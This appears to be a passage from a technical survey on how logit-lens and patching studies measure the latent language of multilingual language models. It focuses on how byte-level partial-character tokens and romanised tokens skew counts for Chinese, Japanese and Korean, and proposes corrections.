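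To measure how common this is, the researchers had five models convert about 130 words from Malayalam into Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek script. For each of the last ten layers, they counted the steps at which a romanised piece had a probability above 0.1. Such pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five scripts, and more often than in the translation, repetition and cloze tasks that Saji and colleagues had studied. This is expected because converting a word between scripts depends on its sound.

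A program that sorts by script correctly labels "ka" as Latin, but it is an error to then count Latin as English. A word list helps with "ka" but not with pieces that are also English words. In one of Saji and colleagues' examples, the layers show "bro" when Llama 2 is about to write добро (*dobro*). The same example also shows "ska", from the Ukrainian word for "Ukrainian". "Bro" even appears in one of the sample lists that passed the dictionary test of Schut and colleagues. Their method can still reject it because GPT-4o also checks the meaning, whereas a simple count of English words would include it.

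For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the losses from romanisation and partial-character tokens would add up. Evidence for the language is left out when a character is split, and is counted as English when a word is romanised. It is uncertain how much romanisation contributes. Saji and colleagues found no romanised Chinese, and the layer-by-layer measurements in *The Latin Substrate* include none of the three languages. The missing partial characters are therefore probably the larger problem for Chinese.

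In the same paper, Gurgurov and colleagues chose the older Llama 2 for their illustration because it has whole tokens for Devanagari characters. The newer Llama 3 has a vocabulary four times as large, but it splits these characters into byte-level pieces, which makes the lens output hard to read.

### Korean

Little lens work on Korean has been published. Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) include a small case study in *Isolating the Language Shell*. They prepared three versions of correct English solutions to about 7,200 school mathematics problems: the original English, a full translation, and English with the key terms in the target language. They then trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on each version and tested them on problems in Korean, Chinese and German.

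On the easier problems, the Korean copies' reasoning was 0.8% Korean after training on English solutions, 12.6% after training on the mixed version and 98.6% after training on the translated version. The researchers then looked at how accessible Korean tokens are at each layer of the Qwen models. They add that this does not directly show which language a model reasons in.

Leaving out partial characters does limited harm in a comparison of this kind. All the copies have the same vocabulary, so the omission lowers the Korean total in each of them, and most of the error cancels when the copies are compared. The error remains in comparisons between languages. In Qwen3.8, whose vocabulary may differ somewhat, single-byte tokens are about three times as frequent in Korean text as in Chinese text. A count that left out both these and longer partial-character tokens would tend to make Korean look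 weaker than Chinese at the same layer.

The Korean total is also the easiest of the three to correct. Every character that begins with EB or EC is a Korean syllable, so a program can add the tokens that start with those bytes without risk of including Chinese or Japanese.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses a related method to read Korean out of Llama 3.2 1B. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal vectors into many directions, called features, each of which responds to a narrow range of inputs. The study multiplies features that respond to Korean text by the output matrix, as the lens does with a whole hidden vector, and lists the ten tokens that each feature promotes most.

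For one feature in layer 4 and another in layer 12, the lists contain "Kim", "Seoul" and "Korean", all in Latin letters. Sorting by script would label both features Latin, and matching against a word list would probably label them English, although they respond specifically to Korean text. Lists made up mainly of Korean script appear only in the last layer. In one of these, nine of the ten tokens are readable Korean, including 척, 찰 and 어나, and the tenth prints as an empty box. Llama 3.2 has a byte-level tokenizer, so the box could be part of a Korean syllable or a complete character that the font lacks. The token's number in the vocabulary would show which, but the list gives only the printed text.

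## How far discarding or merging these tokens changes the count

The effect of dropping partial-character tokens rather than counting them is limited by their total probability. If they make up 1% of a readout, every rule gives nearly the same result, but at 30% the choice of rule can change which language ranks first.

A readout divides into four parts that add up to one:

E + N + B + O = 1

E and N are again the masses of English and of readable non-English tokens. B is the mass of partial-character tokens (F in the previous section), and O is the mass of everything else, mainly digits and punctuation. The true non-English mass still lies between N and N + B if O contains no non-English text. That condition fails when a program counts the Chinese full stop 。 as punctuation, or unreadable tokens as symbols.

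### Three counting rules applied to one readout

Take an invented readout with E = 0.40, N = 0.10, B = 0.30 and O = 0.20. Of the 0.30 in B, 0.18 is on the lead bytes of Han characters, E4 to E9. The English share below is E divided by the sum of E and the non-English mass:

| Rule | Non-English mass | English share |
|---|---|---|
| Drop B | 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 80% |
| Merge only the Han lead bytes | 0.28 | 0.40 / 0.68 = 59% |
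| Merge all of B | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.80 = 50% |

English is four times as probable as everything non-English under the first rule, a share of 80%, and equally probable under the last, a share of 50%. The share would rise to 0.70 / 0.80, or 87.5%, if all of B belonged to English text, for instance to curly quotation marks and emoji. That is implausible when the prompt asks for a Chinese word, so the true share is then probably between 50% and 80%.

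The gap between dropping B and merging all of it follows a simple formula:

gap = (English share after dropping B) × B / (1 − O)

In the example this is 0.80 × 0.30 / 0.80, or 30 percentage points. The share can't exceed one, so the gap can't exceed B / (1 − O). With B at 0.01 and O at 0.20, the limit is 1.25 percentage points. A study that published only B and O for each layer would therefore let readers calculate the largest gap its rule could cause.

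Merging can change the shares without changing the order. It puts non-English ahead of English only if B is larger than E − N, and in the example B equals E − N.

### When English holds more than half

If E is above 0.5, then N, B and O together are below 0.5. Chinese would still have less than English even if every partial-character token, every other non-English token and all the punctuation were counted as Chinese, so no treatment of bytes can put another language first. This limit is useful because it needs only E, and most studies measure some version of E but not B.

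Within the limit, the order of the languages stays the same, but their shares can still change. Suppose E is 0.51, N is 0.01, B is 0.45 and O is 0.03. Dropping B gives an English share of 98%, and merging it gives 53%. A paper that drops B could correctly identify English as the latent language here and still greatly overstate its lead.

The limit applies to a single readout, but published curves usually show averages over many prompts. Suppose English has a probability of 0.90 in six of ten prompts and 0.05 in the other four, where a Han lead byte has most of the remaining probability. English then averages 0.56, which is more than Chinese, even though the latent language is probably not English in four of the ten prompts.

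If English's average share across prompts is m, English must exceed half in at least a fraction 2m − 1 of them, because prompts where it has half or less contribute at most 0.5 each and the others at most 1. An average of 0.56 therefore guarantees an English majority in only 12% of prompts, and an average of 0.50 or below guarantees none. If English reaches 0.80 in every prompt but at different layers, the average may still stay below half at every layer.

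The limit also weakens when E includes tokens that may not be English. Under the starting-token rule, E for "flower" includes "f" and "fl", which also begin the French word "fleur". If E is 0.55 and "f" accounts for 0.10 of it, only 0.45 is certain to be English, and the limit no longer applies. A researcher can avoid this by counting only the token for the whole English word, if the vocabulary has one. The total probability of all Latin-script tokens is a poor substitute for E because it includes French, German and romanised words.

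Latin tokens can be in the majority even when a readout contains no information. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, sorted the 151,936 tokens of the Qwen3 vocabulary into four families, with 94,666 in Latin script and 27,658 Chinese or Japanese. If a layer spread its probability evenly over this vocabulary, Latin tokens would receive 62% and Chinese and Japanese tokens 18%. A researcher should therefore apply the limit only where the entropy is low, and only to tokens that are clearly English.

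### What the published English peaks allow

Wendler and colleagues plot the English word's probability as an average over 353 translation prompts, or 139 for the other two tasks, and don't print the peak values. Their entropy figures do set a minimum for the probability of the top token, though this token may not be the English word in every prompt. If a readout has an entropy of H bits, its top token has a probability of at least 2^−H. The middle layers of the largest Llama 2 have an average entropy of 1 to 2 bits, so the top token's average probability is at least one half where the entropy is 1 bit and at least one quarter where it is 2 bits.

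The printed figures thus neither establish nor rule out an English majority. This would be easy to check because the study's code and data are public and its English words are single tokens. For each layer, a researcher would only have to count the prompts in which a token such as "flower" has more than half the probability.

Zhong and colleagues' scores, which multiply token probabilities, could also satisfy the limit. A word's score can't exceed the probability of its first token, so if an English word scores above 0.5 in one prompt, its first token alone has more than half the probability. The English scores likewise appear only as curves, each averaged over 166 examples.

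*Language Defaults Before Content* reports that when Google's Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, translates from English into Norwegian, the average probability mass on English function words rises from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then falls to 0.03 by layer 33. With an average of 0.47, these words could hold a majority of the mass in anywhere from none of the prompts to 94% of them. The total English mass is probably higher, since function words are only part of English. But the target language is Norwegian, so the figure doesn't settle the question for Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

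Other published numbers can't be used this way. Schut and colleagues report how often an English equivalent appears among the top tokens, but a top token can have a probability of only 0.05. Shares rescaled to add up to one can't be used either, because an English share of 60% could come from an E of 0.06. No published figure for the three languages therefore shows or rules out an English majority in a single readout.

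### When merging counts too much

Merging B into the non-English total is right only if the tokens would go on to form non-English characters, and in mathematical text many would form symbols instead. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues ran through Qwen3.8's tokenizer, non-ASCII byte tokens made up 0.63% of mathematical web text, compared with 0.44% of Chinese web pages and 0.045% of English ones. A quarter of those in the mathematical text came from private-use characters, mostly left over from an old symbol font, and some of the rest came from mathematical operators and other symbols. Lens studies often use mathematics problems, so a byte token in one of their readouts may be part of a symbol.

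Other scripts cause the same problem. With the MiniMax tokenizer in that study, byte tokens make up 12% of Hebrew text and 82% of Armenian text, compared with 0.79% of Chinese web text. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023) noted that Llama's byte tokens also encode other languages, which makes it hard for the model to learn a Chinese meaning for them. This may matter little in a prompt about Chinese alone, but a comparison of many languages needs a rule that separates the scripts.

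*Language Confusion Gate* includes one of the few published rules for classifying partial-character tokens by language. The study aimed to stop models from inserting characters of the wrong language, so its program had to assign every token to a family. For a token that starts but doesn't finish a character, the program finds the lowest and highest code points that the first two bytes allow. If this range overlaps a block of Han characters or kana, the token counts as Chinese or Japanese. For example, E5 87 allows U+51C0 to U+51FF, all of them Han characters. If the program can't determine a family, it classifies the token as a symbol.

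The rule has two weaknesses when used for measurement. One is that overlap is a loose test when only one byte is known. The byte F0 can start any character from U+10000 to U+3FFFF, which includes rare Han characters but also most emoji, so applying the test to F0 alone would count the start of an emoji as Chinese or Japanese. The second byte distinguishes them, since F0 9F covers emoji but no rare Han characters. The other weakness is that the program puts fragments it can't place in the symbols category. These fragments belong to B, and if a researcher reports them as part of O, N + B is no longer an upper bound on the non-English mass.

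Continuation bytes need separate treatment because any probability they have at a character boundary is not a prediction of the next character. It could be noise or an early trace of a later token. Schut and colleagues observed such a trace in Dutch, where "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken". In either case, this probability should not be added to the next character's language.

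Merging can also count one non-English language's characters as another's. Suppose a model is about to write Japanese, and the 0.10 for N in the invented readout consists of 0.06 for kana and 0.04 for Han characters. If a program assigns Han characters and their lead bytes to Chinese, Chinese gets 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22 and Japanese only 0.06. The combined total is reasonable, but the order is wrong. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* avoids this error by reporting only English and non-English tokens, and *Language Confusion Gate* by treating Chinese and Japanese as one family. Neither approach can identify Japanese as the latent language.

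Small models add another source of error, because some of their byte sequences don't form any character. Moon and colleagues trained translation models with 65 million parameters and Llama 2's tokenizer. Of 5,000 test outputs from Japanese into Korean, 1,522 contained invalid UTF-8, compared with 33 from English into Chinese. In *Beyond Perplexity*, a model with 355 million parameters needed 4.2 billion training tokens before its rate of valid UTF-8 levelled off, twice as many as its general prediction error needed to level off. A model's prediction error can therefore suggest that it is well trained while some of its B still belongs to byte sequences that don't form any character.

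A model can complete a partial character as a valid character that isn't the intended one. When that model received a sentence and the start of a character missing from its vocabulary, it completed the intended character only about 60% of the time. This matters most when a researcher credits a lead byte to one expected word, and less for language mass, since a wrong Han character still counts as Han.

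### Which models are most exposed

Dropping B distorts the count most when a model is about to write a character that has no token of its own, which happens often in models with small byte-fallback vocabularies. *How does a Language-Specific Tokenizer affect LLMs?* (2025) found that 48.61% of Llama 2's tokens in Korean test sentences were bytes. For Llama-2-ko, which adds Korean tokens, the figure was 0.98%, and the average sentence shrank from 325 tokens to 129.

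These shares allow a rough estimate of B at the final layer. If each split Korean character takes three byte tokens, 100 Llama 2 tokens of Korean text contain about 16 split characters and 51 ordinary tokens. Lead bytes are then about 24% of the tokens that start at a character boundary (16 out of 67). A model whose probabilities matched these frequencies would give lead bytes an average probability of 24% at those positions. For Llama-2-ko, the same calculation gives about 0.3%.

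If O is 0.20, the gap between dropping and merging could be as large as about 30 points when B averages 0.24, but less than half a point when B averages 0.003. The estimate does not cover the intermediate layers, where the model may represent a concept before selecting its first byte.

The next table compares the share of Korean text that becomes byte tokens in five models. The first two rows and the last three come from different texts, so small differences between them mean little:

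| Model | Vocabulary | Byte tokens in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 48.61% |
| Llama-2-ko | Llama 2's plus Korean tokens | 0.98% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 130,560 | 3.47% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 200,064 | 1.95% |
| Qwen3.8 | 248,320 | 1.30% |

The last three figures again leave out longer partial-character tokens, so they understate how much those models are affected. Still, how well a vocabulary covers a particular script seems to matter more than its size. Adding Korean tokens to Llama 2 brings it to about the same level as Qwen3.8, whose vocabulary covers many more languages.

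A larger vocabulary does help when it is spread over many scripts. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) compares ordinary byte-level tokenizers with ones that encode bytes differently. In Cyrillic text, the new encoding saves about 0.48 tokens per sentence with a vocabulary of 16,000 but only 0.015 with one of 256,000, probably because a large vocabulary rarely needs pieces of characters in a well-covered script, so their encoding hardly matters.

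LLM-jp-4 is probably among the least affected models. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), its tokenizer has 196,608 tokens for only English, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. The developers trained it on about 22 gigabytes of text with full character coverage, which gives every character in that text a token, and included 256 byte tokens for everything else. A Japanese, Chinese or Korean character should therefore need bytes only if it never occurred in the training text.

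The choice of test words can matter as much as the choice of model. A test on Qwen3.8 that uses common nouns will rarely include a split Han character, but one that uses personal names, place names or classical Chinese may include many. In Korean, ordinary words may also contain split characters.

### The nearest thing to a direct measurement

No published study appears to report how much probability falls on partial-character tokens at each layer for Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The closest is *Language Defaults Before Content*, in which Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer applied the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B at the end of translation prompts, each with five worked examples. At every layer, they added up the probabilities of tokens in each script, of characters used in only one of two related languages, and of English function words.

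For translation from English into Norwegian, the average share of Latin-script tokens stays near 0.50 up to layer 15, then rises to 0.81 at layer 17 and 0.94 at layer 19. All other tokens, including byte tokens, can therefore have at most 0.06 on average at layer 19. This bound applies to the average and does not establish which language leads in each prompt. The 0.50 share in the early layers may reflect no preference, since a flat distribution over the vocabulary would also give Latin-script tokens a large share.

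In translation into Russian, Cyrillic mass stays between 0.05 and 0.10 up to layer 23, reaches 0.38 at layer 24 and ends at 0.97, so B can be at most 0.03 by the last layers. In translation into Chinese, Han mass also begins to rise at layer 24, but Qian and Scherrer give no values in their text. Subtracting the Latin and Han masses from one at each layer would give an upper limit on B for Chinese.

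That limit would hold only if the program did not count byte tokens as Latin. If it checked token names such as 0xE5 instead of the decoded text, it would count every byte token as Latin, because "x" is a Latin letter.

Dropping B could also produce the late rise of Han mass. If Gemma put much of its probability on lead bytes before layer 24, Han mass would stay low even while the model was already preparing to output a Chinese character. This seems unlikely because Gemma has a large vocabulary and was translating ordinary sentences, and because Cyrillic mass rises at the same layer even though Gemma has whole tokens for common Cyrillic letters. Reporting B would show whether lead bytes delayed the rise.

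### A test of the counting error

A lens already calculates the probability of every token, so a better measurement needs no new kind of readout. For each prompt and layer, a researcher could report E, N, B and O separately and split B into the following groups:

- lead bytes and longer beginnings of Han characters (E4 to E9)
- beginnings of kana, Korean syllables and emoji, as far as the known bytes identify them
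- continuation bytes and other leftovers from an earlier character
- the thirteen bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8

At a character boundary, comparing the last two groups is a check on noise. If the lens gives the average continuation byte as much probability as the average lead byte there, the probability on lead bytes is little evidence that a character comes next. If the answer is Chinese and nearly all of B is on Han lead bytes, merging those bytes is reasonable.

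The main comparison would be between words that have their own token and words whose first token is a byte. Both sets should come from the same language, have similar frequency and length, and have single-token English translations. Frequency matters because tokenizers give tokens to common characters first, and a model may rely more on English for a rare word however it is tokenized. Llama 2 suits this test because it splits many fairly common Han characters into bytes. In Qwen3.8, Korean offers better matches.

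Different results would point to different causes:

| Split words compared with one-token words | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| E is the same, N is lower and B is higher by a similar amount | The usual count misses Chinese, Japanese or Korean tokens |
| E is higher in the middle layers | The model relies more on English for split words |
| E and B are the same, N is lower and O is higher | The layer has not yet settled on a language for split words |

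The first result would mean that earlier studies undercounted these languages but judged English correctly. The second would support Wendler and colleagues' suggestion that a missing token strengthens the detour through English. Both could occur, and the size of each change would then show how much of the apparent detour comes from counting.

The final layer can supply weights for the partial-character tokens. For each one, the researcher finds how often the model goes on to complete a Chinese, Japanese or Korean character, using either samples or the exact method from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. If w(t) is that fraction for token t, the corrected non-English mass at layer j is

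N*_j = N_j + the sum of w(t) × p_j(t) over all partial-character tokens t

A token such as EC would get a weight close to one, and F0 would get a much lower weight in chat logs full of emoji. At the final layer, the corrected total should match the language of the text the model writes next. If it doesn't, the token list or the weights are wrong.

Using the same weights at an intermediate layer assumes that a token means the same thing there. This assumption is weakest in the early layers, where Gurgurov and colleagues warn that the lens can be poorly calibrated. The uncorrected values should therefore appear beside the corrected ones.

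A second check is to repeat the readout with all rows of the output matrix scaled to the same length, which would show whether a lead for English or Chinese depends on differences in row length. A token's score depends on its row's length as well as its direction, so a long row can raise the token's probability at every layer. *Language Confusion Gate* found that 10.74% of Qwen3-8B's Chinese and Japanese tokens were among the 5% of tokens with the longest rows, compared with 4.61% of its Latin tokens. In Gemma 3 12B, the shares were 0.94% for Chinese and Japanese tokens and 5.04% for Latin tokens.

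Training a further correction on sample text can make the result depend on the language of that text. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) tested a lens that first transforms the intermediate vector with a matrix estimated from 100 texts. On 39 of 80 prompts for a Qwen model, the most frequent script across the layers was Latin when those texts were English and Chinese when they were Chinese, although the model's vectors were identical in both cases. For a second model, Ministral-3-8B, changing the language of the texts changed the top token on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, while choosing new texts in the same language changed it on 1% to 10%. The plain logit lens has no matrix to fit, so it is the safer choice for measuring B, and the weights w(t) should come from text in all the languages under comparison.

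## Checks that do not depend on one token readout

The corrections in the previous section improve a count, but the count is still based on the tokens that an intermediate layer seems to favour. Researchers can also test how the rest of the model uses that layer's vector, without decoding tokens directly from the layer.

### Copying a vector from one run into another

Activation patching needs two prompts. A researcher runs the model on the source prompt and saves the hidden vector at one position and layer. The researcher then runs the model on the target prompt, replaces the corresponding vector with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run. Nothing else changes in the second run, so any difference in the output comes from the copied vector.

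Dumas and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B. In their example, the source prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts. The most probable answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copied vector | Answer | Concept from | Language from |
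|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Target prompt | Target prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | Target prompt | Source prompt |
| 17–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | Source prompt | Source prompt |

Up to layer 11, copying does not change the translation, even when the vectors come from prompts with random words in random languages, which have no correct answer. In these layers, the last position apparently holds little more than a marker that an answer comes next. From layer 12 it also holds the output language, and a few layers later the concept. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the reverse.

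This result doesn't require decoding a token at layer 12. The later layers use the whole vector, including directions that hardly affect a lens's scores. *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, makes this contrast with the logit lens, which it calls "purely observational".

### Whether a concept is tied to a language

The table fits two explanations. Llama 2 might store the concept independently of language, or it might store a German "book" and a French "book" as different concepts and translate between each pair of languages.

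To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated and overwrote its vector at a chosen layer and all later ones. Copying from a single source prompt made the model write "book" in Chinese when the patch began at any layer from 0 to 15. They then replaced the source vector with an average over five prompts for the same concept. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages included Korean.

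If each vector is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_L, the average is

mean = z_C + the mean of the five z_L

Averaging across languages preserves the concept part, and it raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would mix five different representations, and the translation should get worse. Averaging over five different prompts for the same pair of languages did not raise the probability in this way, so the improvement came from mixing languages. The researchers found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

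This is good evidence against separate versions of a concept for each language, but weaker evidence against the model converting words into English internally. If it converted all five words into something close to English "book", the five vectors would be nearly the same and their average would work just as well. The result is therefore consistent with either a language-neutral concept or one that leans towards English. Other evidence favours some lean towards English. Schut and colleagues found that adding a vector to steer a model's output works better when they compute the vector from English text, even if the input and output are in another language.

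### Bytes in the final answer

Patching removes the need to interpret tokens in the middle layers, but the answer still needs a score. Dumas and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens that can start the expected word, so the problems with that rule still apply at the final layer. For example, the first character of 柠檬 has the bytes E6 9F A0. If the vocabulary lacks a token for that character, the Chinese score depends on whether the list of starting tokens includes 0xE6.

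Leaving the byte out would lower the Chinese curve at every layer where the model answers in Chinese. It would not easily move the layer at which Chinese gives way to Italian, because the same words would be missing before and after the change. Including the byte could confuse two concepts, such as "lemon" and "tree" (树, E6 A0 91), but the study drops pairs whose words share a starting token. Byte errors can therefore distort the height of the curves but are fairly unlikely to change the order of language and concept.

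With a final-layer readout, unlike an intermediate one, the patched model can also keep generating tokens until the character is complete. The researcher can then compare the finished word with the expected one.

### English at layer 16, Chinese at layer 24

*Language Defaults Before Content* scores finished text in this way, using whole sentences. Qian and Scherrer took passages that exist in many languages and selected those that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. They applied the patch only while the model generated its first output token, and the model generated the rest without it.

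In a successful run, the copied vector could carry the content of the passage, the choice of language or both. To separate these, the researchers also copied vectors from runs on a different passage and vectors averaged over many passages. If these work as well as the vector for the right passage, the effect can't come from that passage's content.

For pairs whose better direction is into English, the change came between layers 15 and 16. Similarity (on a scale from 0 to 100) to the English reference translation rose from 8.0 to 28.5 with the right passage and from 7.8 to 28.5 with a different one. Depending on the pair, 68% to 94% of the outputs switched to English.

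Content followed one layer later. In a multiple-choice reading test, copying vectors from a run on the same question in a language the model handles better gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying vectors from other questions never gave accuracy much above the 25% expected from guessing.

Most switches to languages other than English appeared only at layers 22 to 24. When the researchers tried to turn Khmer output into Chinese, they succeeded in at most 44% of cases. With closely related languages, the patch hardly worked: 12% for Norwegian and Swedish, and 8% for Ukrainian and Russian. Two other models showed the same order:

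| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The last column comes from the two pairs of related languages, where few outputs switched, so those layers are less certain than the others.

This order may not conflict with the result for Llama 2, where the output language came before the concept and did not arrive in two steps. The vector that Dumas and colleagues copied in that experiment came from a prompt asking for Italian, and in Gemma, widely used languages in Latin script also switched early, at layers 15 to 17. A vector from a prompt asking for Chinese would better test whether the two studies disagree.

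The lens totals by script in the same paper, described in the previous section, can now be compared with the patching results for Gemma:

| Script or language | Lens total begins to rise | Patching begins to switch the output |
|---|---|---|
| Latin script and English | Layer 16 | Layers 15–17 |
| Han characters | Layer 24 | Mostly layers 22–24 for targets other than English |

The two columns treat partial-character tokens differently. For the patching results, the researchers identified the language of complete outputs with a detector and by counting characters. The bytes of a split character have been combined by that stage, so none can be left out. The lens totals count tokens by Unicode block, and the paper gives no rule for a token without a complete character. A token such as 0xE5 probably counts towards no script.

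The agreement makes it less likely that missing bytes caused the late rise of Han characters. If Gemma had been computing Chinese lead bytes from layer 18, for example, and the lens had not shown them, copying the vector at layer 18 might already have switched the output to Chinese. The switch usually required copying the vector from several layers later.

This argument has a gap because, after a patch at layer 18, the remaining layers can still attend to the target prompt, which names the other language, and undo the change. Patching therefore finds the layer from which a choice holds, but the choice may have begun earlier. Qian and Scherrer warn that a failed patch does not show that the information is absent. Their method also can't measure how much probability the lens total omits at any layer.

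The agreement also does not establish that Gemma passes through English on the way to Chinese. The vectors that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English. The evidence that English appears when the target is another language comes from the lens, and the paper describes lens results only for translation from English. Some of the English in the middle layers could therefore be left over from the source sentence. Translation from Japanese into Chinese would avoid that problem, but the study includes neither Japanese nor Korean.

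Qian and Scherrer also tried to produce the switch with features from a sparse autoencoder, another way to examine a vector without reading tokens from it. Removing the features linked to the original language, adding those linked to English, or doing both produced English in only 0% to 5% of outputs. Adding a single direction, the average difference between good and bad runs, switched most outputs to English. A list of features that respond to a language may therefore not include what makes the model write in it.

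### Lenses fitted to a collection of text

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions as the last one. Fitted lenses instead estimate from sample text how to convert a layer's vectors into the form the output step uses.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the tuned lens matches the model's final prediction better than the logit lens does. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because it is trained to produce that match. If a middle layer points towards "flower" whenever the model is about to write 花, a lens trained on such cases learns to turn the "flower" direction into the 花 direction. The readout then shows Chinese throughout, although the model itself has not changed.

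Training a tuned lens on English text would put little pressure on it to turn "flower" into 花, because the correct final token is nearly always English. So a tuned lens doesn't always hide English, and the direction of its bias may depend on the language of its training text.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which has a different aim. It estimates how a small change to a layer's vector would affect the final vector at the same position and at all later ones, then averages the effect over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix J_j for each layer j, and the readout is

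lens(h_j) = softmax( U · norm( J_j · h_j ) )

A high Jacobian lens score means that the vector tends to make the model write a token now or later, across many contexts. At the start of 准 (E5 87 86), a Jacobian lens could therefore give 87 a high score because it is the second byte, whereas a logit lens should give it almost no probability. The readout still does not show the order of the bytes or which character they belong to. The paper says that the basic lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and mentions extensions for longer words.

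The Ministral-3-8B results from *Sparse Readout Prism*, mentioned in the previous section, come from Jacobian lenses that the researchers fitted on separate sets of 100 English or Chinese texts. The table shows by layer how often two lenses disagreed on the most probable token over 80 prompts:

| Fitting texts | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
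| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Two English sets | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese sets | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

Two sets in the same language disagree so rarely that chance differences between samples can't explain the gap between English and Chinese.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts, and using 300 texts per language instead of 100 made little difference. With a simpler fitted lens related to the tuned lens, disagreement reached 94%. The Qwen figures may be slightly too low because the researchers compared Qwen's tokens as decoded text, in which two different partial-character tokens can both appear as the replacement character and count as a match. For Ministral, they compared token IDs, which avoids this problem.

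For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the lens fitted on English decoded Qwen's layer 26 vector as "London", and the lens fitted on Chinese decoded the same vector as 伦敦. The study also broke down both tokens' scores into features shared across the vocabulary, and the same feature contributed most to each score. The two tokens shared a top feature in 44% of the cases where Qwen's English and Chinese lenses disagreed, and in about 60% for Ministral. In those cases, the tokens seem to share much of their meaning and differ in language.

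A count by script from a fitted lens therefore depends on both the model and the text used to fit the lens. If most tokens are Latin under the English lens and Han under the Chinese lens, neither count shows which language the layer favours. *Sparse Readout Prism* raises this objection to *Verbalizable Representations*, which took English tokens from a Chinese prompt as a sign that the model computes in English. Fitting on a mixture of languages wouldn't solve the problem, because the count would still depend on the proportions chosen.

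The probability mass on partial-character tokens probably also depends on the text used to fit the lens. With Llama 2's vocabulary, the next token is often a Han lead byte, such as 0xE5, in Chinese text but hardly ever in English text. A tuned lens trained on Chinese is therefore much more likely to learn to give 0xE5 a high score than one trained on English. No study in this group reports that comparison. Researchers who use a fitted lens could repeat the count with at least two fitting languages and publish the result for each.

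The plain logit lens needs no training text, but it still biases comparisons between languages. It decodes every layer in the coordinates of the last one, so a language whose representation changes more between the decoded layer and the last will look weaker than it is.

### Letting the model write several tokens

A model can complete a split character by generating several tokens, which a single readout can't do. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes a general method for generating text from a hidden vector. A researcher takes the vector from one run, inserts it at a chosen position and layer in a different prompt, and lets the model continue. The new prompt can be a request for a description, or it can contain a few examples of repeated items so that the model repeats whatever the vector represents. In this framework, the logit lens is a special case with almost no computation between the vector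 and the output.

Given an inserted vector for 准备, the model might write the bytes E5, 87 and 86, which together encode 准. It chooses each byte based on the ones before it, and the inserted vector remains available throughout. The researcher sees 准 instead of a replacement character and doesn't need a rule that assigns E5 to a language.

Dumas and colleagues used the repeating kind of prompt to check their patching result for Llama 2. The source concept became readable in the source prompt's output language from layer 16, which fits the table at the start of this section. They also had models write whole definitions in English, French and Chinese from averaged vectors, and scored each definition by its similarity in meaning to dictionary definitions. Definitions written from the patched vectors scored about as well as, or better than, those the model wrote when it saw the word itself.

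The definitions show that a vector can identify a concept without an intermediate token. They don't reveal a latent language, because the examples in the new prompt determine which language the model writes in. Even a prompt that only repeats items contains words such as "king" and "hello", which could tilt the output towards English. Anyone counting scripts in the output would have to vary the language of the prompt, for the same reason that a lens must be fitted on more than one language.

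There is also a more basic problem, which is that the writing model has knowledge of its own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared two such methods with a model that saw only the original text and no hidden vectors. The questions concerned simple facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. LIT is a later method that trains the writing model to answer questions about vectors from all positions in a layer. The average accuracies were:

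| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

The vectors gave no overall advantage. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the vectors. Answers based on the reconstruction matched LIT's on most of the tasks, so LIT could have recovered the prompt and answered from memory. In another test, they gave the writing model knowledge that the model under study lacked, and the writing model used that knowledge in its answers.

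Using an unrelated model as the writer would make its mistakes easier to tell apart, but it can reduce accuracy. When Ministral was used to describe Llama's vectors, LIT's accuracy fell to between 0% and 20%, depending on the task.

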